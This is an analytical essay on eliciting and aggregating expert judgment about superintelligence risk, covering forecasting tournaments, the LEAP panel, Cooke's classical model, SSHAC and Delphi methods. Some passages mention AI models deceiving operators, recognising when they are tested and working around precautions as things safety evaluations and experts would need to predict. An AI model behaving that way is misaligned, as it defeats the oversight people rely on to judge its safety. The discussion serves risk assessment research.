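Forecasting skill may still be relevant to long-run risk. With 169 people, a true correlation of 0.15 in either direction could easily show up as zero. Scores based on 38 questions also reflect a good deal of luck, which makes real correlations look weaker. If luck accounted for three-quarters of the variation in scores, a true correlation of 0.3 would appear as 0.15. The questions also mostly rewarded people who expected little to happen within three years, an expectation that could be badly wrong over eight decades.

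The experts did better on the AI questions, but those questions measured what AI could do, so the results are limited evidence about who is right on extinction risk. The two sides of the adversarial collaboration already agreed that very powerful AI would probably exist by 2100, and disagreed about what it would do to people. Rosenberg and colleagues found that progress in many AI capabilities, although a common topic of debate, was not a strong crux. Correctly predicting the Olympiad result shows good judgment about AI's mathematical ability, which is only a small part of the case for a high extinction risk.

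The next large batch of XPT questions resolves in 2030. On one of them, superforecasters gave a 1% chance, and experts a 9% chance, that the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. The answers will test forecasts made eight years ahead, which is still a short horizon compared with that of a forecast for 2100.

### Forecasts since the tournament

Forecasters have continued to underestimate AI, though not on every question. Late in 2025, the median expert on LEAP, the Forecasting Research Institute's standing panel, expected the best model to solve 14% of the problems in a hard programming test by the end of 2026. The institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after that survey wave closed. The median expert had expected that score at the end of 2030.

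Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored forecasts against the previous 18 months of AI progress. Superforecasters and the public had underestimated it most. AI experts had done better but still expected slower progress than occurred, and only company leaders had mostly been slightly too optimistic. Todd, a LEAP panellist, included his own mistakes. He had expected faster progress than most, but predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. Models reached 94% by September. In the December 2024 ESPAI round, the median researcher expected AI to solve a famous open problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize problem, in about 2054. Todd writes that AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, and that it had solved hundreds of other important open problems by October.

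Todd chose which forecasts to score, and many of them depended on how fast models improve, so one surprise can account for many of the misses. Most forecasters were right that AI would not yet have large effects on GDP or employment. A separate comparison, Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, reports more accurate forecasts. The median forecast for FrontierMath at the end of 2025 was 40%, and the actual score was 40.7%. The one large miss was on Cybench, a cybersecurity test, where respondents underestimated progress by 20 points. These respondents forecast over a much shorter period than the XPT's participants, which probably made the task easier.

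Forecasters who underestimate how fast AI's abilities will improve don't necessarily underestimate its dangers. But LEAP's results on catastrophic risk show that many forecasters link the pace of progress to the level of risk.

### What LEAP's panellists expect

Murphy and colleagues set up LEAP to replace bold claims about AI with forecasts precise enough to be proved wrong. The panel began with 339 experts, including AI scientists, industry leaders, economists and policy researchers. Organisers send the panel new questions every month.

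The ninth wave, from 19 May to 10 June 2026, covered major risks. Panellists estimated the chance of a global catastrophe, related to AI, that would kill more than a tenth of the world's population within five years. They gave separate answers for a world of slow progress by 2030, in which AI is a capable assistant, and for one of rapid progress, in which AI can match or surpass the best humans at both mental and physical tasks. Critics had already disputed the wording of these scenarios. The Forecasting Research Institute published these medians for experts:

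| Progress by 2030 | Catastrophe by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

The AI in the rapid scenario is close to superintelligence, though possibly a little weaker. The experts' median estimate of the risk by 2100 in that scenario was 10%, so no majority of the panel put it below 10%, a limit far looser than any a government would plausibly accept. As with ESPAI, though, the panellists judged a general scenario and not a particular system with a safety plan.

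The two rows also show why mistakes about the speed of AI progress matter. Suppose an expert accepts both medians for 2100 and, for simplicity, assumes progress is either slow or rapid. If the expert gives rapid progress a 20% chance, the overall risk of catastrophe is 3.6%. If faster advances lead the expert to raise that chance to 50%, the risk becomes 6%, although the expert has learned nothing new about whether anyone can control AI.

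The panel thought smaller disasters were much more likely. The median expert gave a 62% chance that by 2050 an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage. The superforecasters' median was 70% and the public's was 35%. If such an event occurred, both experts and superforecasters gave even odds that it would happen by 2035. They most often expected it to come from cyberattacks or errors that AI introduced into critical infrastructure.

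Superforecasters were slightly more worried than experts about an event on this scale, the reverse of the XPT's result on extinction. They may have found it easy to extrapolate from ordinary accidents and cyberattacks, which have many precedents. In their written reasons, panellists broadly agreed that faster progress raises the risk by leaving less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether warning events would lead governments to step in before a disaster could kill a tenth of humanity.

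The tenth wave, which ran from 16 June to 7 July, covered benefits. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*, the median expert expects US life expectancy in 2100 to be 95 years after rapid progress and 85 after slow progress. Tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria would together kill about 500,000 people in 2050 in the rapid case and 1.65 million in the slow one. The same experts thought the risk of catastrophe was five times as high in the rapid case, so a panellist could want rapid progress for its benefits while considering it very dangerous. The forecasts alone do not show how many panellists would accept that risk for the benefits.

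### Watching for a consensus

A consensus that superintelligence can be safe would presumably form over years, and a single survey could not show whether a majority view would last. Asking the same panel the same question repeatedly can show whether opinions are converging and whose are changing.

In LEAP's eighth wave, in April and May 2026, panellists reconsidered how important AI would be by 2040. On the scale they used, level 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity, and level 9 is a technology of the millennium, such as agriculture. The Forecasting Research Institute compared the answers of 264 experts and superforecasters with their own answers from the previous summer. The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89, so the gap between the groups fell by about half. The share of experts who considered level 8 the likeliest outcome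 grew from 38% to 53%. One would expect changes like these when a consensus starts to form, though this one would concern AI's importance, not its safety.

Although the average rose, some panellists moved in the other direction: 15% went up by more than a point and 11% went down by more than a point, while about three-quarters stayed within one point of their earlier answer. Two surveys of different people could have found the same rise in the average, but not how many individuals had changed their minds.

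Returning to the same people also makes small shifts easier to detect. Let σ be the standard deviation of opinion, n the number of panellists and ρ the correlation between a person's answers in the two waves. The standard error of the change in the average is

σ · √(2(1 − ρ) / n).

The correlation between answers in two survey rounds, ρ, is zero for independent samples. If panel members' answers have a correlation of 0.8, the panel measures the change between rounds as precisely as two independent samples, each five times its size.

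A panel's average can move without anyone changing their mind if the most sceptical members get bored and leave. The organisers can limit the comparison to people who answered both times, as the institute did, but they cannot tell how the views of those who left changed. Members may also converge because they read many of the same reports, including those about the panel. An authority using a panel to watch for consensus would therefore want written reasons with each answer. A shift towards "safe" would be much more convincing if members cited new tests of AI systems than if they cited the previous wave's median.

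### Disagreement that survives debate

In the adversarial collaboration, the two groups still disagreed after months of argument, even though both had time, paid attention and understood each other's main arguments. An ordinary survey could not have shown that the disagreement would persist under these conditions. A briefing pack or a well-run conference is therefore unlikely to produce a consensus on AI risk.

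The two sides of the debate were also waiting for different evidence. Sceptics wanted demonstrations of dangerous behaviour or lethal technology, while the concerned group's most important questions were about progress in alignment research. Many of the answers that would change one group's views would not affect the other's. A successful alignment method, for example, might reassure the concerned group without much affecting people who had never found the danger plausible. Research intended to create agreement would therefore have to address both groups' questions.

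Both groups would also change their estimates substantially if their own peers did. Rosenberg and colleagues think this is more likely to reflect trust in the peers' reasoning than a wish to conform, but they could not separate the two. If people do follow their peers, a group's later unanimity would be weaker evidence than the number of people who agree suggests.

The organisers chose the project's 22 participants for their strong disagreement, so the project does not show what share of AI experts hold either view. The participants would still be valuable members of a later panel because they have resisted each other's arguments for so long. If both the sceptics and the concerned participants came to accept that a particular superintelligence would be safe, persuasion alone would be an unlikely explanation, since they had already failed to persuade each other.

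## Weighting experts by their measured accuracy

Forecasting tournaments and panels publish medians that count every participant equally. An analyst could instead test the experts first and give more weight to those who do well. The best-known procedure for this is the classical model, which the mathematician Roger Cooke set out in a 1991 book. *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment* (Colson and Cooke, 2017) covers 33 professional studies that had used the model since 2006, for clients including the British government and the US Environmental Protection Agency.

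### How the classical model works

In the procedure Cooke describes in *Classical Model Performance Measures and Combination*, the analyst writes calibration questions from the experts' own field, often about ten, and each expert answers each question with three numbers, the 5%, 50% and 95% quantiles. In a study for the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, for example, 48 experts were asked how many of 11,277 samples of raw ground beef had tested positive for salmonella in 2016. The answer was 200. An expert who gave 50, 180 and 600 would be assigning a 5% chance to the true figure being 50 or lower, an even chance to it being 180 or lower, and a 5% chance to it being above 600.

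The three numbers divide all possible answers into four intervals. If the expert's probabilities are right, the true answers should fall into these intervals in the proportions p = (0.05, 0.45, 0.45, 0.05). After n questions, the analyst finds s, the proportions in which the true answers actually fell, and calculates

2nI(s, p) = 2n · Σ s_k · ln(s_k / p_k), summed over the four intervals.

I(s, p) is zero when the two sets of proportions match and grows as they diverge. If an expert's probabilities are right and the questions are independent, 2nI roughly follows a chi-square distribution with three degrees of freedom. The calibration score is the area of that distribution beyond the expert's value of 2nI, which is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least this badly by chance.

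Suppose two experts answer ten questions each.

| | Below 5% value | 5% to 50% | 50% to 95% | Above 95% value | 2nI | Calibration score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected on average | 0.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 0.5 | | |
| Expert A | 1 | 4 | 4 | 1 | 0.89 | 0.83 |
| Expert B | 4 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 21.1 | 0.0001 |

For expert A, the sum is 2 × (1·ln(0.1/0.05) + 4·ln(0.4/0.45) + 4·ln(0.4/0.45) + 1·ln(0.1/0.05)), or 0.89. A's score of 0.83 is the highest possible on ten questions, because each interval must contain a whole number of answers. Expert B's ranges missed the truth on seven of the ten questions, when they should have missed it on about one. A calibrated person would do that badly about once in 10,000 attempts.

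An expert could get a good calibration score by giving very wide ranges, so the analyst also calculates an information score. For each question, the analyst takes the smallest range that contains every expert's numbers and the true answer, and usually extends it by 10% at both ends. If r_k is the share of this range that lies in an expert's interval k, the expert's information on that question is

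Σ p_k · ln(p_k / r_k),

and the information score is the average over all questions. On a range from 0 to 100, an expert who answers 30, 50 and 70 gets 0.55, and one who answers 40, 50 and 60 gets 1.15. Halving the width of the range thus roughly doubles the score, whether or not the answer is right.

An expert's weight is proportional to their calibration score times their information score, or zero if their calibration score is below a cutoff. The analyst uses these weights to pool the experts' probability distributions into a weighted average. To choose the cutoff, the analyst tries different values, scores each resulting pool as if it were another expert, and keeps the value that gives the highest product of the two scores.

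Calibration affects this product far more than information does. Even if expert B's information score were twice expert A's, A would have about 4,000 times B's weight. In real panels the best and worst calibration scores commonly differ by a factor of 10,000 or more, so a few people get nearly all the weight. In 12 of Colson and Cooke's 33 studies, including one with a panel of 21, the weighted pool had exactly the same scores as the best single expert, presumably because that expert had all the weight.

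### Whether the weights improve the answers

Experts differ in how well they judge their own uncertainty. Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2020), in *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting*, report that about three-quarters of 530 experts had calibration scores below 0.05. To check whether the differences were just luck, they randomly shuffled the answers within each of 49 panels a thousand times. In 20 panels, the average calibration score was higher than in 95% of the shuffled versions. Luck alone would produce about two or three such panels.

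It is harder to show that weighting improves the pooled estimate. The weighted pool beat an equally weighted one in 32 of Colson and Cooke's 33 studies when both were scored on the questions that set the weights. *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) objects that such comparisons favour Cooke's method, because they score the result with the method's own formula and on the same questions used to set the weights.

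Colson and Cooke used cross-validation to address the second half of this objection. In a study with ten calibration questions, for example, they set the weights using eight, scored the pool on the other two, and repeated this for all 45 ways of choosing the eight. The weighted pool did better in 26 of 33 studies, which would happen about once in 1,000 times if the weights made no difference. By 2020, it had done better in 42 of 49.

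The comparison still used Cooke's own measure, however, which rewards both calibration and narrow ranges. The weighted pools scored higher overall only because their ranges were narrower. In the 49 studies, their average calibration score on the held-out questions was 0.43, compared with 0.54 for equal weights. An engineer choosing the thickness of a wall might welcome a narrower range with slightly worse calibration, but an authority trying to rule out a catastrophe might well not, because it has most reason to fear an overconfident range.

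Cooke and colleagues also used a simpler measure, the distance between the median of the pooled estimate and the true value. Averaging the experts' medians typically gave an error 1.65 times as large as the weighted pool's, and 1.46 times as large as that of a pool that combined the experts' whole distributions with equal weights. These ratios imply that the equally weighted pool's errors were only about 13% larger than the weighted pool's. In the salmonella example, the average of the medians was 533, while both pools came close to 200. Most of the improvement therefore came from asking experts for ranges and combining their whole distributions, which an analyst can do without scoring the experts.

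The decision analyst Robert Clemen had raised the problem of new questions in 2008, in *Comment on Cooke's classical method*. He removed one calibration question at a time, set the weights using the rest, and tested the pool on the missing question. Performance weights did better in 9 of 14 studies, which could easily be chance. Cooke (2008) called this the most important issue Clemen had raised, but he has since argued that the test is biased. Suppose one expert gives a coin an 80% chance of heads, another gives it 20%, and ten tosses produce five heads and five tails. The experts did equally well, so the pool gives heads a 50% chance. If the analyst leaves out one tail, the first expert looks four times as good as the second, and the pool gives the omitted tail only a 32% chance.

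Cooke's argument explains why Clemen's test would understate the benefit, though the coin example exaggerates the effect by using two experts with opposite errors. *The Value of Performance Weights and Discussion in Aggregated Expert Judgements* (Hanea, McBride and colleagues, 2018) describes the debate as heated. Opponents of performance weighting say that stable differences between experts are too hard to measure. Equal weighting often does quite well compared with more elaborate methods.

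A recent simulation suggests that the cutoff may be part of the problem. Calleo (2026) generated panels of eight artificial experts, some well calibrated and some not, and tested their pooled judgements on new questions in *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model*. Performance weights without a cutoff reduced the error score by 13% to 19% compared with equal weights. With the optimised cutoff, the score ranged from 6% better to 1% worse than with equal weights, because almost all the weight went to one or two experts. An authority using performance weights would probably do better to spread them across more experts.

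### Ice sheets

Climate scientists have used the classical model to forecast sea-level rise, which, like a forecast about superintelligence, involves some outcomes that nobody alive will see. In 2013 Jonathan Bamber and Willy Aspinall published an elicitation on how much melting ice sheets would contribute. According to *Foundational Aspects for Incorporating Dependencies in Copula-Based Bayesian Networks*, a later study asked experts questions such as how many millimetres run-off from Greenland would add by 2100 if the world warmed by 5°C. For the same warming, *Ice sheet contributions to future sea-level rise from structured expert judgment* (2019) gives 7.5 metres as the 95th percentile of the ice sheets' total contribution by 2200. Planners can use that figure, which a simple count of opinions would not have provided.

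The evidence that weighting improved these estimates is weak. In Colson and Cooke's data, the ice-sheet panel had ten experts and eleven calibration questions. The weighted pool scored more than twice as high as the equally weighted pool on the questions used to set the weights, but 12% lower in cross-validation.

The later panel, from 2018, had 20 experts and 16 calibration questions. Cooke and colleagues set the weights using 13 of the questions, and repeated this for all 560 possible sets of 13. Eight experts received some weight at least once. For seven of them, the weight ranged from zero to one, so leaving out a different three questions could change whether one expert supplied the whole answer or none of it. Cooke and colleagues accept that cross-validation supports the general method and not any specific set of weights.

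### American nuclear practice

US nuclear regulators have relied on expert judgment for decades but have not made performance weighting their standard approach. NUREG-1150, published by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission in 1990, assessed the risk of severe accidents at five power plants. Lorenz and Fritz (2026) note in *Scalable Delphi* that several hundred experts estimated hundreds of quantities for the study over several years. The analysts generally gave each expert on a panel equal weight when averaging their distributions.

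The 1997 guidance from the Senior Seismic Hazard Analysis Committee (SSHAC) on estimating earthquake risk at nuclear sites departs further from Cooke's approach. The people who run a SSHAC study try to represent the centre, body and range of views that the informed technical community would hold. Later guidance refers to "technically defensible interpretations". Experts present their own models and must also evaluate everyone else's, and those running the study must explain how the final distribution reflects the views they heard.

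The 1997 SSHAC guidance distinguishes several meanings of consensus. For example, experts might all believe the same value, or all accept that a certain distribution fairly represents the community's views. SSHAC does not require the first kind. A seismologist who expects strong shaking and one who expects weak shaking can both accept the same distribution, because it includes both their views.

Applied to superintelligence, the SSHAC approach could produce agreement that informed estimates of catastrophe run from, say, 0.1% to 30%. That would be useful to a government, and experts on both sides could endorse it honestly. It would not meet the condition in the *Statement on Superintelligence*, which is agreement that superintelligence will be safe. But it would at least include a small minority with a credible account of how a safety plan could fail, whereas the classical model could give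 that minority no weight if they scored badly on ten calibration questions.

### Calibration questions for superintelligence

Questions about superintelligence can't be used to calibrate experts, because their answers aren't known. Users of the classical model always face a milder form of this problem, because they consult experts about things they cannot observe in time. They defend the method by noting that the calibration questions come from the same field. Ice-sheet experts can be tested on ice sheets that scientists measure, but AI researchers have no superintelligence to measure. An analyst would need substitute questions, and a reason to think that people who did well on them would also judge superintelligence well.

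Near-term AI benchmarks are the easiest to use for measuring experts' accuracy. An analyst could ask experts for ranges for next year's scores on 20 tests and wait for the results. AI company staff might already know some of the scores from unreleased models, and would have to skip those questions to avoid skewing the comparison.

The results would also be far from independent. If a new training method improved every model at once, the true scores could land above nearly everyone's ranges on all 20 tests, and a careful expert would fail 20 questions because of one surprise. Calleo shows that if every pair of questions has an underlying correlation of at least 0.25, no number of questions in the standard format is worth more than about 15 independent ones. In Calleo's main estimates for three real studies on political violence, conflict and oil, 18 to 21 questions were worth only 11 to 13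 independent ones. In the simulations with strong dependence, a test based on the usual score wrongly failed up to 68% of well-calibrated experts, although it was designed to fail 5%.

There is no evidence that skill at short-run forecasting transfers to long-run forecasting. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), the Forecasting Research Institute found no link between participants' short-run accuracy and their beliefs about long-run risk.

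**Results of safety evaluations** are closer to the subject. Before developers test a new model, experts could predict how often it will deceive its operators, or how often a monitoring system will catch it. Lorenz and Fritz tried a related idea in cybersecurity, with panels of language models instead of human experts. Each panel saw how often other AI agents had succeeded at hacking tasks and estimated the success rate of an agent whose result was missing. For the two most advanced models they used, the estimates correlated with the actual results at 0.91 to 0.98.

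The panels' ranges contained the true value only 39% to 80% of the time, depending on the benchmark, and Lorenz and Fritz warn against reading them as calibrated confidence intervals. On one benchmark, the largest errors came when the missing agent was better than every agent the panel had seen. Experts would have to make the same kind of estimate for a superintelligence, because it would be better than every system in any record of evaluations.

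Lorenz and Fritz treat success on checkable questions as a necessary condition for trusting an estimator. An authority could likewise use safety evaluations to exclude people who cannot predict how current models behave. Using them to set weights would require more confidence that skill at these predictions carries over to questions that cannot be checked. An expert could predict every test result correctly and still be wrong about a system that recognises when its makers are testing it.

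Test questions could cover past technologies, whose long-run results are known. An analyst could ask AI researchers for the accident rate of early jet airliners, or how many years passed between the first medical X-rays and the first safety standards. Most would not know the answers and would have to give ranges that reflect their uncertainty. This would test a general habit of admitting ignorance, which might transfer to forecasts about AI better than knowledge of benchmarks does.

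But the evidence for the classical model comes from questions in the experts' own fields, and questions about the history of technologies such as aviation are outside AI researchers' field. The choice of cases could also decide who does well. Optimists would do better on technologies that people feared more than they needed to, and pessimists would do better on cases like asbestos and leaded petrol. Much of the disagreement among experts is also about whether AI could understand its operators' precautions and work around them, which none of these technologies could do.

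As soon as a survey closes, an analyst can score experts on how well they predicted other experts' answers. As in the XPT, though, people could score well by knowing what their colleagues think. If most of the field shared a mistaken belief about AI control, the people who knew that belief best would score highest, and many of them would hold it themselves. A lone dissenter who understood the majority could score just as well, so the scores couldn't be used to tell who was right.

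Safety evaluations seem the most promising of the four, though a mixture would be better than any one alone. Agreeing on the mixture would be hard. Cooke and colleagues say that in the 2018 ice-sheet study, agreeing on the calibration questions took longer than producing them. Agreement would probably be harder in AI, because the experts would be deciding whether to lift a prohibition, and both sides would know that the questions determined the weights.

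### Testing very small probabilities

Even excellent substitutes would not fully test experts' accuracy if the certifying question asked whether the risk was below 1 in 1,000. The usual version of the classical model tests the ranges experts give for quantities, such as millimetres of sea level. For events, experts sort their forecasts into bins, and Hanea and colleagues describe bins ten percentage points wide. Forecasts of 0.1% and 5% would fall into the same bin, although the first is at the limit and the second is 50 times higher.

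Narrower bins would require far more questions. Suppose an expert gives a 0.1% chance to each of 100 independent events, when the true chance is 1%. The probability that none of them happens is 37%, and in that case the expert would look accurate. With 1,000 questions the probability falls to about 0.004%, so the error would almost certainly show. No panel of busy scientists would answer 1,000 questions, and an analyst would struggle to write that many independent ones about AI.

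An authority could use calibration questions to learn that an expert tends to be overconfident, which is useful, but not to determine whether the expert's estimate of 0.1% should have been 1%.

### A precise estimate from a divided panel

Cooke calls the weighted pool the "decision maker" because it is a distribution that someone who has to act could adopt as their own. It can be a good estimate of the quantity, but the procedure doesn't require the experts to agree with it or with each other. Suppose six of ten experts put the risk of catastrophe at 0.1% and four put it at 20%. The pooled estimate would be 0.1% if two of the six got all the weight and 20% if one of the four did, but the panel would be just as divided in either case.

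How an analyst combines ranges can also hide disagreement. If one expert's 90% range is 0 to 1 and another's is 10 to 11, averaging the endpoints gives 5 to 6, which neither expert thinks likely. Averaging their distributions preserves both possibilities. De Vries and van de Wal averaged quantiles in this way when they reanalysed the 2013 ice-sheet answers. Bamber, Aspinall and Cooke (2016) responded in *A commentary on "How to interpret expert judgment assessments"*. When they tested the method on the 33 studies that Colson and Cooke later used, the combined ranges failed the 5% calibration test in 18 of them.

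Cooke (2025), in *Wisdom or Madness*, studied 40 panels with 698 experts and found that agreement did not predict how well a panel performed, so an authority cannot rely on it in place of calibration questions. In panels that were well calibrated overall, experts whose ranges tended to hit and miss the same true values as their colleagues' were better calibrated than the rest, but in badly calibrated panels such experts were worse. An outsider would have to know which kind of panel it was to interpret the agreement, and for superintelligence there are no true values to check.

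## Delphi panels

The organisers of a Delphi panel usually hope that panellists will agree more as they read one another's answers and reasons and revise their own, whereas analysts who use the classical model don't need experts to agree. If the share of a panel accepting a certifying question rose from 70% in the first round to 90% in the last, the organisers would have to find out why before calling the result a consensus.

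### The procedure and its origin at RAND

Researchers at the RAND Corporation, a think tank that worked for the US Air Force, developed the Delphi method in the 1950s. RAND had earlier studied how to combine the published forecasts of horse-racing tipsters, which could be checked within a day. *An Experimental Application of the DELPHI Method to the Use of Experts* (Dalkey and Helmer, 1963) describes the first Delphi experiment, in which seven experts estimated how many atomic bombs the Soviet Union would need to cut American munitions output by a given amount. Their first answers ranged from 50 to 5,000. After five questionnaires, the highest was only about twice the lowest. Dalkey and Helmer wanted the group's "most reliable opinion consensus". The answers moved closer to consensus, but no later event showed whether they were reliable.

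*Experiments in Group Prediction* (Dalkey, 1968) lists three basic features of the Delphi method. Organisers collect opinions individually and do not reveal who gave which answer. They control what panellists learn about the group between rounds, often by sending only a statistical summary. They also express the group's opinion as a statistic, such as a median, so nobody has to negotiate a joint statement. In most of RAND's experiments, answers converged strongly from round to round.

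The classic Delphi panel uses four questionnaires. *Systematic Use of Expert Opinions* (Helmer-Hirschberg, 1967) describes how organisers find the range containing the middle half of the answers, then invite anyone outside it to defend their answer or reconsider. If the middle half of a panel put some risk between 2% and 10%, a panellist who had answered 30% would be asked to justify or reconsider that answer, while one who had answered 5% could leave theirs alone. This collects unusual arguments efficiently, but it makes dissent more work than agreement.

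Organisers also have to decide when to stop. *The Delphi Technique*, a 1986 experiment with six rounds, found that groups' answers became stable after the fourth. A panel can be stable without agreeing, for example if it splits 60 to 40 in every round. Studies also define consensus differently, which *The Human-AI Hybrid Delphi Model* (2025) lists among the common weaknesses of Delphi studies, so readers have to check each study's definition.

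### A panel on 24 AI risks

Alexander Saeri and colleagues recruited the 272 experts for *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* through four channels. They emailed people from a database of authors and conference attendees, asked participants to nominate colleagues, let experts nominate themselves on a public form, and approached others through professional networks. They could track invitations only for the first two channels, where 163 of 826 people (20%) completed the survey. The other 109 apparently came through the public form and the networks, so the study has no overall response rate. The team acknowledges that people who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may be more worried than other experts.

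In September 2025 panellists gave their first ratings and could add written reasons. In October they saw charts of the group's ratings, the anonymous comments and a language model's summary of those comments, and could then revise their answers. The team repeated this in November. Of the panellists, 214 (79%) completed all three rounds.

Panellists rated the severity of a risk only if they considered themselves knowledgeable about it. The number of raters therefore ranged from 34 for environmental harm to 163 for lack of transparency, with 125 for AI pursuing goals that conflict with human ones. All 272 experts considered every risk only when naming their three greatest concerns, though news reports could easily give the impression that they had all rated each one. Their answers varied widely, and the most common choice was weapons and cyberattacks, at 26.8%.

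### What the panel agreed about

Panellists rated from 1 to 5 how vulnerable each group in society was to each risk, and how responsible the group was for dealing with that risk. According to the main text, the team counted a rating as a consensus if at least 90% of the answers were within one point of the median and more than 60% were exactly on it. The supplement gives the second figure as 50%, and the chart captions include only the 90% threshold.

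By this test, the panel reached consensus for most risks that companies developing general-purpose AI are highly or primarily responsible for dealing with them. Panellists gave similarly high ratings to governments, regulators and standards bodies. They also agreed that AI users and the wider public are very vulnerable to most of the risks. Agreement was strongest at the top of the scale, where 81% of the ratings with a median of "extremely vulnerable" reached consensus, compared with 14% of those with a median of "moderately vulnerable". Part of this difference may come from the scale itself, because panellists couldn't choose a rating higher than "extremely vulnerable".

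The rule is reasonable for ratings of degree, but it would be a poor way to certify that something is safe. The table shows two invented panels of 100 experts who rate the safety of a superintelligence from 1 (very unsafe) to 5 (very safe).

| | Panel D | Panel E |
|---|---|---|
| Rate it 4 (safe) | 62 | 52 |
| Rate it 3 (uncertain) | 30 | 40 |
| Rate it 2 (unsafe) | 8 | 8 |
| Within one point of the median | 92 | 92 |
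| Consensus if more than 60% must be on the median | Yes | No |
| Consensus if more than 50% must be on the median | Yes | Yes |

In panel D, the organisers could report a consensus that the system was safe even though 38 of the 100 experts would not call it safe. In panel E, 48 experts would not call it safe, and whether the organisers could report a consensus depends on which version of the rule they apply. An authority would do better to count only the experts who rate the system 4 or higher.

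The subject of the agreement matters too. The study's discussion describes disagreement about vulnerability as largely factual and disagreement about responsibility as largely a matter of values. A panellist who says that developers are primarily responsible for controlling their systems may still doubt that anyone can control them.

### Severity and the missing consensus test

Panellists rated the severity of each risk by dividing 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, for the five years to 2030. Assuming that organisations and governments carried on as they were, the panel gave catastrophe an average probability of at least 10% for 18 of the 24 risks. Panellists then repeated the exercise assuming that organisations and governments would make practical, cost-effective efforts to reduce the danger.

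| Risk | Catastrophe by 2030, business as usual | With pragmatic mitigations |
|---|---|---|
| AI with dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% |
| Centralisation of power | 18.0% | 11% |
| AI pursuing goals in conflict with human ones | about 17% | 9% |
| Competition between developers or states | 16.6% | 7% |

Even with mitigations, no risk fell below 5%, but "catastrophic" covered a wide range of harms. It could mean more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or damage such as a global collapse of democracy. One panellist pointed out that if a million software engineers who earned $100,000 each were out of work for a year, the loss would count as catastrophic even in an otherwise flourishing world. Another wrote that AI-assisted scams had already passed the threshold. Experts who gave the same probability may therefore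 have been thinking of different events. The 18 figures also can't be added together, because one event could belong to several categories.

The team did not test for consensus on severity because it judged that the usual thresholds don't suit answers given as probability distributions. This choice was defensible, and averages were more informative for setting priorities, but it means that the study's best-known result is an average rather than a finding of agreement. On severity, the experts disagreed most about how much probability to give to catastrophic outcomes. They also disagreed more about risks without a historical record, such as misaligned AI, than about familiar ones such as cybercrime.

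An authority would need those estimates and could write a test for them in advance, for example that 90% of panellists must put the chance of catastrophe below 1%. The team also deliberately kept its description of "pragmatic mitigations" short, which left the safeguards vague, and it accepts that panellists may have imagined different policies.

### How far answers moved

The study gives no figures for how far ratings moved between rounds, so readers can't tell how much of the final agreement already existed in September. The supplement does include panellists' written reasons for changing or keeping their answers.

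Some of the changes in ratings look like learning. One panellist raised the vulnerability of schools and universities to risks from interacting AI systems from minimal to high after reading the comments, citing student records, the uneven quality of schools' IT departments and the possibility that tutoring programs would repeat one another's errors. Other panellists resisted the majority. One who rated regulators as minimally responsible for fraud compared them to judges, whom nobody blames for the crimes they try. Another moved further from the group, raising several ratings for overreliance on AI because the others seemed to be underestimating it.

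The team chose these excerpts partly because they were distinct and concrete, which probably favours panellists with interesting reasons. Someone who thought "everyone else says 4, so I'll say 4" was less likely to write a comment or have it selected. To save time, the team also pre-filled the later rounds with each panellist's earlier answers, so an unchanged answer may show conviction, or only that the panellist clicked past it.

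### Learning and conformity

Critics have suspected for decades that Delphi panels produce agreement through conformity. One of the harshest critiques came from RAND, where Delphi was developed. Sackman (1974), in *Delphi Assessment*, judged the conventional method unreliable and scientifically unvalidated, and thought it should be used only for informal exercises to generate ideas.

Giving panellists false feedback directly tests for conformity. Scheibe, Skutsch and Schofer report such an experiment in a 1975 handbook edited by Turoff and Linstone. They misled panellists about how the group had answered, and the panellists' answers initially moved towards the false figures. The panellists can't have been learning from their colleagues' knowledge, because the figures did not come from their colleagues. They may still have been behaving sensibly, since a person who believes that twenty competent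 people gave a different answer has some reason to reconsider even without social pressure. But an authority that later counted this person's vote as a separate judgment would be counting the same opinion twice.

Jan Lorenz and colleagues studied convergence on questions with known answers in *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect* (2011). They asked 144 students in Zurich factual questions, such as the length of the border between Switzerland and Italy, and had them answer each one five times. Between attempts, some students saw the average of the others' estimates, some saw every estimate and some saw none. Those who saw other people's estimates gave increasingly similar answers and became more confident, but the group as a whole did not become more accurate.

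A standard identity helps to explain how this can happen:

average squared error of individuals = squared error of the group's mean + variance of the answers.

Suppose five people answer 2, 6, 10, 14 and 18 when the truth is 20. Their mean is 10, which has a squared error of 100, and the variance of their answers is 32, so the individuals' average squared error is 132. If everyone then moves halfway towards the mean, the answers become 6, 8, 10, 12 and 14. The variance falls to 8 and the individuals' average squared error falls to 108, but the group's mean is still 10, and the most accurate person has moved from 18 to 14. Someone who saw only the second set of answers might well trust the group more because its members largely agree.

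Convergence can improve the mean estimate if the people who know least move the most. A Delphi panel makes this possible because experts with good evidence can keep their estimates and explain that evidence to the others. Researchers dispute whether this happens in practice. Fred Woudenberg, in his 1991 review *An Evaluation of Delphi*, found no evidence that the method was more accurate than other ways of collecting judgments. He concluded that panels reach consensus mainly through pressure to conform, conveyed by the statistical summary.

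Gene Rowe and George Wright were more favourable in a 1999 review. Delphi groups did better than the simple average of separate individuals in 12 studies and worse in two, with two ties. They did better than ordinary discussion groups in five studies and worse in one, with two ties, but had no consistent advantage over other structured procedures. Rowe and Wright also warned that laboratory versions differed from the original method in important ways, including how much the panellists knew and what feedback they got.

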